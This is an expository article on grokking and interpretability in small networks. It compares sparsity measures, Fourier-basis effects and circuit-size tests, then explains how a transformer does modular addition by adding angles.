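# Sparsity and circuit clarity in late training: do networks become easier to interpret as they generalise?

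## Background: delayed generalisation, circuits and three meanings of "clearer"

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalise long after it has fit its training data perfectly. Researchers first saw it in small networks trained to complete arithmetic tables. For thousands of training steps, such a network correctly answers every example it was trained on but does little better than guessing on the rest. Then, with no new data, it starts to get the rest right too. Around the same time, the network's weights often concentrate on fewer neurons or fewer wave frequencies, and in a few cases researchers have worked out from the weights what calculation the network performs. It is harder to say whether networks in general become easier to interpret as they generalise, largely because "easier" can mean different things.

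A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The most common rule, ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums as they are. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights start out random. Each training step computes the network's answers on some examples, measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

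The training loss is the loss on the examples used for training. The researcher also holds back some examples, never uses them to adjust the weights, and measures the test loss on them (many papers say "validation" instead of "test"). If the training loss falls and the test loss doesn't, the network has overfitted. Its weights are then called a memorising solution, because they fit the training examples without capturing the rule behind them. Accuracy counts right answers, while the usual loss also depends on how much probability the network gives them, so the loss can keep falling, and the weights can keep changing, well after training accuracy reaches 100%.

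### The first report of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of the form a ∘ b = c. The operation ∘ could be addition or division modulo 97, for example, or the composition of two permutations. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could not tell from the input that 5 comes after 4. It trained on a random part of the table and had to predict the remaining entries.

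In their best-known run the operation was division modulo 97 and the training set was half the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed hardly any improvement until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to catch up. The test loss had meanwhile got worse, climbing from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it turned. Anyone who followed the common practice of stopping when the test loss starts to rise would have missed the whole thing. (A workshop paper by Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) had already announced the finding, which is why some accounts date it to that year.)

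Power and colleagues used weight decay in most of their experiments but switched it off for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They found that long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Near the minimum, the delay is very sensitive to the amount of training data. For permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table available, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some tables, the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training data, even with 95% of the entries to learn from.

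The same paper contains the first hint of readable structure. When the researchers plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a rough circle, which was easier to see in networks trained with weight decay.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking outside arithmetic, on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though in a slightly non-standard set-up and in a relatively weak form. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand tiny networks on one task and found that grokking disappears unless model size, the amount of data and the strength of weight decay are about right. Most of the detailed evidence about what happens inside the network comes from two toy problems.

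### Two toy problems

Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing their sum by p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The problem is small enough to test the network on every remaining pair, so "generalises" here means something close to "always right".

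However, a "memorising" network can do more than recall its training examples. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found that on addition a network beats chance even before it groks. Its accuracy matches that of a lookup table that also answers b + a whenever it has stored a + b. On division, where the order of the numbers matters, they found almost no generalisation before grokking.

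In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the bits at k fixed positions. The network isn't told which positions matter. If they are positions 4, 17 and 31, and they hold −1, +1 and −1, the answer is +1 whatever the other bits are. Merrill and colleagues used n = 40 and k = 3, with 1,000 training strings out of about a trillion possible ones.

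The task is hard because a learner that tries out sets of positions can't tell when it is getting close. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the product over any wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the right answer, even if the set contains two of the three correct positions. With n = 40, there are 9,880 possible triples. In principle, on the order of k log n examples are enough to identify the right one, but a broad class of learning methods, those that work from noisy averages over the data, needs on the order of nᵏ queries. Neural networks do learn the task, and they can grok it when the training set is small.

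Both problems have a compact solution that the researcher knows in advance. A network that has learned the parity rule needs only three of its 40 inputs, so one would expect its weights to concentrate on those three.

### Weight decay and the Fourier basis

Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, so that only those which lower the loss stay large. In the form that Barak and colleagues write down, each training step does this:

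new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight − η × gradient

The gradient measures how the loss changes as the weight changes, η sets the step size, and λ is the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.001, a weight whose gradient is zero halves about every 700 steps. That is slow compared with how quickly these networks memorise, but fast compared with the length of some of these runs, which last tens of thousands of steps. Power and colleagues found weight decay far more useful than most of the other adjustments they tried. On the permutation task, it more than halved the data the network needed.

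The Fourier basis takes a little more explaining, and it matters because "sparse" always means sparse in some description. Take the six numbers

1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½

All six numbers are non-zero, but they are also the heights of a single cosine wave at six evenly spaced points of one full cycle, so "one wave, frequency 1" describes the list completely. A wave of frequency 2 goes through two cycles over the same six points and gives 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½. Any list of p numbers is a sum of sine and cosine waves in suitable amounts. Writing a function on the numbers 0 to p − 1 in the Fourier basis means describing it by those amounts. Conversely, the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 has only one non-zero entry but is a mixture of every available frequency.

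Weights form lists of this kind too. In a network for modular addition, each neuron has one incoming weight for every number that might appear in the input. Pearce and colleagues trained a network of 24 neurons on addition modulo 67, and during training these lists changed from noise into recognisable waves, each rising and falling several times between 0 and 66. The wave-like lists are not sparse as they stand, but they become sparse after a Fourier transform, which computes how much of each wave a list contains. Waves suit this task because they wrap round as clock arithmetic does. The few frequencies that a trained network relies on are called its key frequencies.

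### Circuits, and what "clearer" might mean

A circuit is a part of a network (neurons, attention heads or weights) that carries out an identifiable computation. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. The term goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image-recognition network and defined a circuit as a subgraph made up of features the network detects and the weighted connections between them. It reported that meaningful algorithms could be read directly from the weights. Two later definitions are more modest, in that neither requires anyone to understand the circuit. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a summary of well-known work on the language model GPT-2, defines a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and Northeastern University's *Week 8*, a set of course notes, adds that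 it should be minimal and faithful.

People who say that a network has become clearer may be making any of three claims. The first is concentration, meaning that fewer weights, neurons or frequencies hold most of the total magnitude. The second is isolation, meaning that a researcher can keep a small circuit, discard everything else and still get the same behaviour. The third and strongest is explanation, meaning that a person can state the algorithm and verify that the network carries it out.

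The three meanings of "clearer" need not hold together, but they all do in the most famous case, which is probably why people conflate them. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network relies on five key frequencies, and removing the others slightly improves its performance. The researchers could also state its algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, and check it against the weights, the activations and a set of ablations (an ablation removes or replaces a component to see what the network loses).

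A hand-built lookup table for the same task could use one neuron for each of the roughly 3,800 training pairs. The neuron for the pair (5, 9) has one connection from "a is 5", one from "b is 9" and one to the answer 14, with a threshold so that it switches on only when both inputs match. Each neuron has three of its 339 possible connections, so more than 99% of the possible weights are zero, and by that measure the network is extremely sparse. Yet it contains no smaller circuit that does its job, because deleting any one neuron loses one training answer. It also gives no answer for pairs outside the table. A person can still explain the whole network ("find the pair, read out the answer"), so explanation doesn't strictly need a small circuit.

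A small circuit can also be hard to explain. Merrill and colleagues found that after grokking sparse parity, 6 or 8 neurons out of 1,000 were enough to reproduce the whole network's predictions. This isolates the circuit convincingly, but what those neurons compute is less certain. One known construction for the parity of three bits uses 8 neurons, one for each pattern the bits can take, and another uses 6. The researchers speculate that the network has found some variant of these. The matching neuron counts support that idea but don't establish which algorithm the network uses.

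The more sobering example is *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. It has 16 neurons and 432 weights, smaller than many circuits researchers have cut out of larger models, so there is hardly anything left to isolate. ARC worked out what several of the neurons track (one holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the latest) and built by hand a 22-neuron network that does the task with 99% accuracy. But the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one, and they count the trained network as unexplained. The largest network they think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

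Under ARC's strict standard, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by deduction from its weights, without sampling its answers. ARC met this standard for a network with 10 weights, deducing an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Olah and colleagues used a looser standard based on seven kinds of evidence, including a circuit rebuilt by hand that behaves much like the original. Even a reader who finds ARC too strict can accept the point about the handmade network, that knowing an algorithm that solves the task is different from knowing the one the trained network uses. Work on larger models also separates finding a network's parts from explaining them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the company Goodfire and collaborators, splits a language model's weights into small subcomponents and offers them as a basis for further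 analysis, which still has to supply the explanation.

When a small network groks, its weights often concentrate. Does that make the computation easier to isolate, and does isolating it make it possible to explain? When researchers describe a clean algorithm, does the network actually run it, or does it only look clean because of the tasks, bases, checkpoints and circuits they chose? How much of this holds for networks with billions of weights, whose tasks have no short solution known in advance?

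## How sparsity and circuit clarity are measured

Concentration is the easiest of the three kinds of clarity to measure because researchers can calculate it from the weights, while measuring isolation takes an experiment. There is no general measure of explanation, though restricted loss and excluded loss come fairly close to one on modular addition because they start from a known algorithm. All of these measures can mislead, sometimes in ways that matter a great deal for grokking.

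### Concentration of weights

The obvious measure is a count. Training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so the researcher picks a threshold ε and counts the weights above it:

count = number of weights with |w| > ε

The result depends on ε, and nothing in the network fixes what ε should be. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a paper from signal processing, called this undesirable and asked what a good measure should do instead. They proposed six requirements, the first four borrowed from economists' work on inequality of wealth:

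- Robin Hood: moving some magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity (unless all the entries were equal to begin with).
- Cloning: joining a list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
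- Bill Gates: once one entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding a zero to the list raises sparsity.

The last two properties follow from the others. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure with the Robin Hood and Scaling properties also has the Bill Gates property, and that if it has Cloning too, it also has Babies. The threshold count satisfies only Babies. For example, if the threshold is below 1, it gives the lists 0, 1, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 4 the same score, because both have three entries above the threshold.

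Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard tested, only the Gini coefficient met all six requirements. To compute it, sort the N magnitudes from smallest, c₁, to largest, c_N, and let T be their total. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 × Σ (c_k / T) × (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini coefficient multiplies each entry's share of the total by a weight that is close to 1 for the smallest entry and close to 0 for the largest. It is 0 when all entries are equal. If n of the N entries are equal and the rest are zero, it is 1 − n/N, so a single non-zero entry among eight gives 0.875 and the value never reaches 1. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) proves that another family of measures also meets the six requirements.

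The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, is

IPR = Σ c⁴ / (Σ c²)²

The IPR of a list with n equal nonzero entries is 1/n, however many zeros the list also contains, so its reciprocal works as an effective number of components. Hurley and Rickard tested the same formula under another name (κ₄, a form of kurtosis) and found that it fails the Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies criteria. The Robin Hood failure is small. Going from 0.3, 1, 2 to 0.31, 0.99, 2 spreads the magnitude more evenly, yet the IPR rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The Cloning failure matters more in practice because joining a list to its own copy halves the IPR, so values from networks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

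Adding zeros raises the Gini coefficient but leaves the IPR unchanged. A list of five equal nonzero entries and five zeros has a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and an IPR of 0.2. Adding 90 more zeros raises the Gini coefficient to 0.95, while the IPR stays at 0.2. Hurley and Rickard consider this an advantage of the Gini coefficient, which makes sense for signals. In networks, however, it makes a wide layer full of dead neurons look sparser than a narrow layer that computes the same function.

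The Gini coefficient and the IPR also rise at different rates as a list becomes sparser. If the number of non-zero entries in a list of 100, all equal, falls from 50 to 10 to 1, the Gini coefficient goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, while the IPR goes from 0.02 to 0.1 to 1. Hurley and Rickard saw this in their simulations, where the IPR hardly moved until the list was already quite sparse and then rose sharply. A network whose weights concentrate at a steady pace could thus show an early, gradual change in the Gini coefficient and a late, sudden one in the IPR. Anyone who wants to know whether sparsity arrives before or after generalisation has to check which measure was plotted.

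A fourth measure is the absolute weight entropy, −Σ |w| log |w|. Golechha suggested in 2024 that a sharp fall in it signals generalisation, and Prakash and Martin (2026) used it as a comparison measure in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. Entropy is normally calculated from shares that add up to 1, but this formula uses the absolute weights without dividing them by their total. A weight of 1 contributes nothing, a larger weight contributes a negative amount, and a weight of about 0.37 contributes the most. Hurley and Rickard tested a version exactly twice as large and found that it failed all six requirements, but they treated a higher value as sparser. If a lower value is treated as sparser, as Golechha does, the measure satisfies Robin Hood but still fails Scaling.

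### The same wave in two bases

All of these formulas take a list of numbers, and a researcher has to decide which list. Take one cycle of a cosine wave at eight points, cos(2πj/8) for j = 0 to 7:

1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71

The squares of these numbers add up to 4 and their fourth powers to 3, so the IPR is 3/16, or about 0.19. The sorted magnitudes are two 0s, four 0.71s and two 1s, which total 4.83. Their weighted shares add up to 0.345, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.345, or about 0.31.

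Now describe the wave in the Fourier basis. Eight points need eight basis waves: a constant, a sine and a cosine for each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and a cosine of frequency 4. The list uses only one of them, so seven of the eight amounts are zero. The IPR is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0.875, the highest value that eight components allow. A list with a single spike behaves the other way round:

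| List | IPR, ordinary basis | IPR, Fourier basis | Gini, ordinary basis | Gini, Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave: 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, … | 0.19 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.875 |
| Spike: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.875 | 0.42 |

Which list is sparser depends on the basis. A long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve has a Gini coefficient of about 0.41 in both the ordinary and Fourier bases, which is higher than the wave's value in the ordinary basis. So a network that turns random weights into perfect waves can become *less* sparse by the ordinary measure while becoming almost maximally sparse by the Fourier measure.

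Even the Fourier basis involves some choice. Shifting the wave by half a step turns it into a mixture of the sine and cosine of frequency 1, which lowers its IPR even though only the wave's starting point has changed. A shift of one whole step makes the mixture equal and gives an IPR of ½. The usual remedy is to merge the sine and cosine of each frequency into a single magnitude.

Researchers also choose which Fourier coefficients to combine before measuring sparsity. Nanda and colleagues took the embedding matrix, which holds 128 numbers for each possible input, applied a Fourier transform across the inputs, and combined the 128 numbers into one magnitude per Fourier component. Their Gini coefficient measures how unequal those magnitudes are. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead computed the IPR of each neuron's Fourier coefficients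 and averaged over neurons. The two methods can disagree completely. In a network that He, Wang and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency, but together the neurons used all 11 available frequencies. That network is about as sparse as possible when measured neuron by neuron, but hardly sparse at all when pooled by frequency.

### Counting neurons by what they do

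A small weight can matter and a large one can be idle, so some measures look at the network's behaviour instead of its weights alone. Merrill and colleagues used the active neuron count for their sparse parity network, which has one hidden layer and answers with the sign of

f(x) = Σ uᵢ × ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ is a constant called the bias, and uᵢ is the neuron's outgoing weight. To get the count, rank the neurons by the magnitude of their incoming weights. Keep the top k, delete the others, and compare the reduced network's answers with the full network's on a chosen set of inputs. The active neuron count is the smallest k for which every answer matches. (Merrill and colleagues' own name for it, "effective sparsity", is unfortunate, because a lower value means a sparser network.)

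Computing the count requires inputs but not their correct answers, and Merrill and colleagues point out that a researcher can watch it fall using the training data alone. The count can be larger than the smallest group of neurons that would reproduce the network's predictions, because neurons are added in order of size. If the largest neuron contributes nothing and the second and third produce the predictions, the count is three. The match must also be perfect. A disagreement on a single input is enough to raise the count, so adding inputs to the comparison can increase it but never lower it.

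Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that stay quiet, averaged over inputs. In the form Prakash and Martin give, with T inputs and n neurons in a layer,

activation sparsity = (1/T) Σ over inputs (1/n) × number of neurons with activation below τ

If three neurons produce 0, 2, 0 on one input and 1, 0, 0 on another, four of the six activations are zero, so the sparsity is 0.67. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the threshold τ has to be slightly positive for zeros to count as below it, which gives the researcher another threshold to choose.

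A network can have few active neurons on each input and still use a large circuit. In the extreme case, the hand-built lookup table for modular addition, only one of roughly 3,800 neurons switches on for any training input. Its activation sparsity is therefore above 99.9%, but its active neuron count includes all 3,800. A network that only memorises can thus score higher on activation sparsity than any network that has learned the rule.

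The measure doesn't move in one direction during training either. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the percentage of inactive neurons fell rapidly while the network memorised and then rose again, turning earlier when weight decay was stronger. The same percentage can therefore occur twice in one run. Prakash and Martin found a worse ambiguity when they trained a network on handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose and, much later, collapsed, while activation sparsity mostly kept rising during both changes. They concluded that one can't tell from rising sparsity whether test accuracy is improving or collapsing without knowing the right cutoff beforehand.

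Prakash and Martin also tried a measure called approximate local circuit complexity. They set 10% of the weights to zero and added up, over the data, how much the network's output probabilities changed. A low value means the outputs depend little on those weights. The value varies with which 10% are removed, and it stayed roughly flat as the collapse approached.

### Rescaling the weights

A measure of how Merrill and colleagues' network is organised shouldn't change if every weight and bias doubles, because the network's answers don't change. Each hidden neuron's activation doubles, and the outgoing weights double it again, so f(x) becomes four times as large. The answer depends only on the sign of f(x), which stays the same for every input.

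The Gini coefficient, the IPR and the active neuron count all pass this test, but the threshold count fails it. With ε = 0.5, the eight-point wave has six entries above the threshold, but only two when it is scaled down to 60% of its size. Weight decay causes this kind of shrinking, so a falling threshold count in a grokking run may be due to weight decay alone.

Absolute weight entropy also fails. It is 0.98 for the wave, 2.16 for a wave half as tall, and −4.73 for one twice as tall. Once most of the weights are larger than about 0.37, increasing them all lowers the entropy, and Golechha proposed a fall in entropy as the sign of generalisation. The weights did grow in Prakash and Martin's run without weight decay. Dividing every weight by the total before taking the entropy would remove this problem.

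A less obvious kind of rescaling affects even the measures that passed. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z). So if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weight by α, its contribution stays the same. Since α can differ from neuron to neuron, infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

A neuron with three incoming weights of 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 5 has one weight above 0.5. Multiplying the incoming weights by α = 5 and dividing the outgoing weight by α makes all four weights equal to 1, which raises the number above 0.5 from one to four without changing the function.

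Rescaling can also change how neurons rank. Suppose neuron A has incoming magnitude 1 and outgoing magnitude 6, and neuron B has 3 and 1. B ranks first by incoming weights. Rescaling A with α = 6 gives it 6 and 1, so A then ranks first. Merrill and colleagues rank neurons by incoming weights only, so their active neuron count could differ between two networks that compute the same function. Ranking by the product of the two magnitudes would avoid this, since α cancels.

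In their case the problem is probably milder than it looks, because long training with weight decay pushes each neuron's two magnitudes towards balance. The squares of neuron A's magnitudes add up to 37. If both magnitudes were √6, about 2.45, the neuron would contribute the same, but the squares would add up to only 12. In a balanced network the incoming magnitude is a fair guide to the product, so the ranking is more trustworthy at the end of training than in the memorising period, and researchers want to compare the two.

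Neither kind of rescaling changes He, Wang and colleagues' IPR when it is computed over one neuron's incoming or outgoing weights, because α multiplies all of those weights equally and a common factor doesn't affect the IPR. Rescaling can change activation sparsity, because a larger α can raise a weak activation above the threshold τ.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted and excluded loss because they had already worked out how their network does modular addition. These losses measure how much of the performance of any earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) came from the finished network's key frequencies.

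1. Train the network to the end and identify its key frequencies, of which there are five in their main example.
2. Load an earlier checkpoint and run it on all 113 × 113 pairs of inputs. For each pair it gives 113 scores, one per possible answer.
3. For each possible answer, arrange its scores in a 113 × 113 table, with a along one side and b along the other. Apply a Fourier transform in both directions. This rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b.
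4. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the 20 terms that belong to the key frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each frequency). Set all the others to zero, turn the result back into scores and compute the loss.
5. For excluded loss, do the reverse. Set the key-frequency terms to zero, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs only.

A falling restricted loss means the key frequencies are becoming sufficient on their own, and a rising excluded loss means the network is coming to depend on them. For scale, a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

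Nanda and colleagues use training data for the excluded loss because memorisation works only there. Early on, the network answers the training pairs from memory. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorising solution to be spread thinly over the whole Fourier basis, so deleting 20 of the 12,769 terms should barely affect it, and the excluded loss stays low. Later, the network uses the key frequencies to answer the same pairs, so the deletion makes the loss high. This change would be much harder to see on test pairs, because the loss would be high both early in training, when the network has only memorised the training pairs, and later, when the deletion removes the algorithm it has learned.

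The excluded loss relies on that expectation about memorisation, which is an assumption. If part of what a network memorised happened to sit in the key frequencies, anyone interpreting a rise in excluded loss would mistake that memorisation for part of the algorithm. The restricted loss measures what the key frequencies could do alone, so it can be low while the full network still answers badly. Computing it discards more than 99.8% of the terms, and with them most of whatever noise the checkpoint contains.

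Both losses also depend on confidence. If a network chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 99%, its loss is 0.01. Doubling all its scores lowers the loss to about 0.0001 without changing any answers. Restricted loss may therefore fall partly because the scores grow, not because the mechanism becomes cleaner. Researchers also take the key frequencies from the finished network, so they are looking for signs of an outcome they already know.

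### The size of a circuit

Minimal circuit size is a more general measure that can be used on language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares a network trained so that most of its weights are zero with an ordinary one. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned both networks to find the smallest circuit that still did the task, then averaged each network's circuit sizes over the tasks.

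The researchers chose two networks with comparable loss on their general training data. Comparing circuit sizes means little without that match, because a poor network might have small circuits simply because it has learned less. The required performance of the circuits has to match too. The researchers could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so circuit size depends on the accuracy required, and a single reported size is one point on a curve of size against accuracy.

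A circuit should also be sufficient, meaning that it does the task with the rest of the network removed, and necessary, meaning that the rest of the network can't do the task without it. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clean example in *MINAR*. They trained a graph neural network with 18,240 connections between neurons to compute shortest distances from a starting point. In this kind of network, each point of a graph repeatedly updates its own numbers from those of its neighbours.

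To find the circuit, they ran the network on each graph twice, once with the original inputs and once with corrupted ones (all edge lengths set to zero and the marking of the starting point reversed). For each connection, they multiplied the change in the sending neuron's activation between the two runs by the gradient at the receiving neuron. This estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried the corrupted signal. They then took the highest-scoring connection, added the best complete path from input to output through it, and repeated this with the next connection.

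The search ended with 10 connections, the number that earlier theoretical work had predicted as the optimum. The circuit was sufficient on its own, with a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. It was also necessary, since removing it raised the loss to about 21,871. The size of that figure means little, because the loss measures relative error by dividing by the network's output and so becomes very large when an output is close to zero.

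Necessity tests can understate a circuit's importance as well as overstate it, so accuracy after deletion is best compared with the highest score a network could get by giving the same answer every time. He, Jenne and colleagues also trained a network to report whether each point can be reached at all. Deleting its circuit cut accuracy from 100% to 82%, which is what a network would score by calling every point reachable.

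Both tests are needed because each is easy to pass alone. The whole network is always sufficient, and a single connection that carries all the input is necessary even though it doesn't do the task. For harder tasks, He, Jenne and colleagues combine the two tests into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of outputs that change when the circuit is removed and the share that stay the same when only the circuit is kept. (This is clearly the intended definition, but the printed formulas have their comparison signs reversed and, taken literally, would give a perfect circuit a score of zero.) A circuit that reproduces 95% of the outputs, but whose removal changes only 20% of them, scores 0.33. Such a circuit probably has a backup elsewhere in the network.

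Circuit size has two weaknesses as a measure. A search may not find the smallest circuit, and nobody knows the true minimum outside rare cases like the shortest-path network. Even in that network, one of the four ways of scoring connections that He, Jenne and colleagues tried missed the 10-connection circuit. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. When Nanda and colleagues cut a side path in their network, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ if they replaced it with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ if they used its average value. Accuracy didn't change in either case, so the path would count as unnecessary if judged by accuracy, but might not if judged by relative loss.

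A circuit can pass both tests without anyone understanding it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to score understanding directly, one weight at a time. An automated procedure removes a weight, records where in a body of text the removal makes a difference, and proposes an explanation of when the weight matters. One of its two checks, recovery, measures how much of the recorded effect the explanation accounts for. This is closer to measuring explanation than any count of connections, but it covers only single weights, and explanations of every weight could still not describe the algorithm.

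### What a researcher must know in advance

The measures differ in how much a researcher has to know before using them, and also in which direction counts as clearer.

| Measure | What it requires | Clearer means |
|---|---|---|
| Count above a threshold | Weights, a threshold | Lower |
| Gini coefficient, IPR | Weights, a basis | Higher |
| Absolute weight entropy | Weights | Lower |
| Active neuron count | Weights, inputs without answers | Lower |
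| Activation sparsity | Activations on some inputs, a threshold | Higher |
| Minimal circuit size | A task, inputs, replacement values, a required performance | Lower |
| Restricted loss | The algorithm and the final key frequencies | Lower |
| Excluded loss | The same, and the training answers | Higher |

Every measure down to activation sparsity can be computed without knowing how the network solves its task. For the Gini coefficient and the IPR, however, this is true only in the ordinary basis. To compute them in the Fourier basis, a researcher has to suspect that waves matter, though not which ones. On modular addition, that suspicion is most of what there is to discover about the network's solution. For a task without a known structure, a researcher would have to try many bases, and one of them may look sparse by luck.

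*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists other blind measures that researchers have applied to grokking. One, local complexity, measures how densely a network divides its input space into regions where it behaves linearly. It works only for networks built from functions like ReLU, and its settings need adjusting for each type of network. Another measures statistical dependence among groups of neurons. The paper's general criticism of such measures, including Merrill and colleagues', is that they detect grokking well enough but lack a theory of why generalisation is delayed.

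Restricted and excluded loss have the reverse problem of being tied to a specific mechanism, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they apply only to small networks on this one task. They also can't be plotted during training, because the key frequencies are taken from the finished network. Using whichever frequencies are largest at each checkpoint would avoid this, but the measures would then track different frequencies from one checkpoint to the next.

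## Modular addition: how the frequency spectrum concentrates

Researchers understand modular addition better than any other task on which networks grok. They know roughly what the trained network computes and can track its frequencies throughout training, so they can check whether the frequencies concentrate before, during or after the jump in test accuracy.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that their network places each number on a circle. For frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle about k times. Adding b turns the point by a further angle wb. This handles the wrap-around of clock arithmetic automatically, because numbers that differ by 113, such as 130 and 17, land on the same point. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine wave, which leaves 56 different frequencies.

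The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and hidden neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
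4. The network adds these cosines over its frequencies. The total is the score of answer c, and the highest score wins.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer, so the output weights can hold them. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one signal by another, while an ordinary layer of weights only adds. Attention can multiply because a head reads from both inputs and scales what it reads from each by a share. The two shares add up to almost exactly 1. In all four heads of this network, the share for a was close to ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In two heads, the signal being scaled had mostly the same frequency as the share, so the output contained the products that step 2 needs. The other two heads had opposite waves that cancelled, which left a stronger copy of the embedding.

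Every cosine in step 4 reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single frequency barely separates that answer from some wrong ones. Take 60 + 70, for which the right answer is 17. Frequency 14 gives 17 a score of 1, but it gives 9 and 25 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives those two answers −0.99, so adding it rules them out, and further frequencies rule out other near misses. A handful of frequencies is enough to separate the right answer clearly. With the five that Nanda and colleagues' network learned (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers score 2.59.

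### Five frequencies out of 56

The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons, and it represented each input symbol with 128 numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single step that used all the training pairs. They set weight decay to 1, which the training software multiplies by the learning rate of 0.001, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step.

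After training, only six frequencies had a noticeable magnitude in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The weights from neurons to answers were also grouped by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 affected the answers almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 4 explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

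A network could contain waves without relying on them, so the researchers also replaced or deleted parts of it and measured the loss:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of those formulas | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
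| Remove the key-frequency signals that the output weights read from the neurons | 5.27 |
| For comparison: equal probability for all 113 answers | 4.73 |

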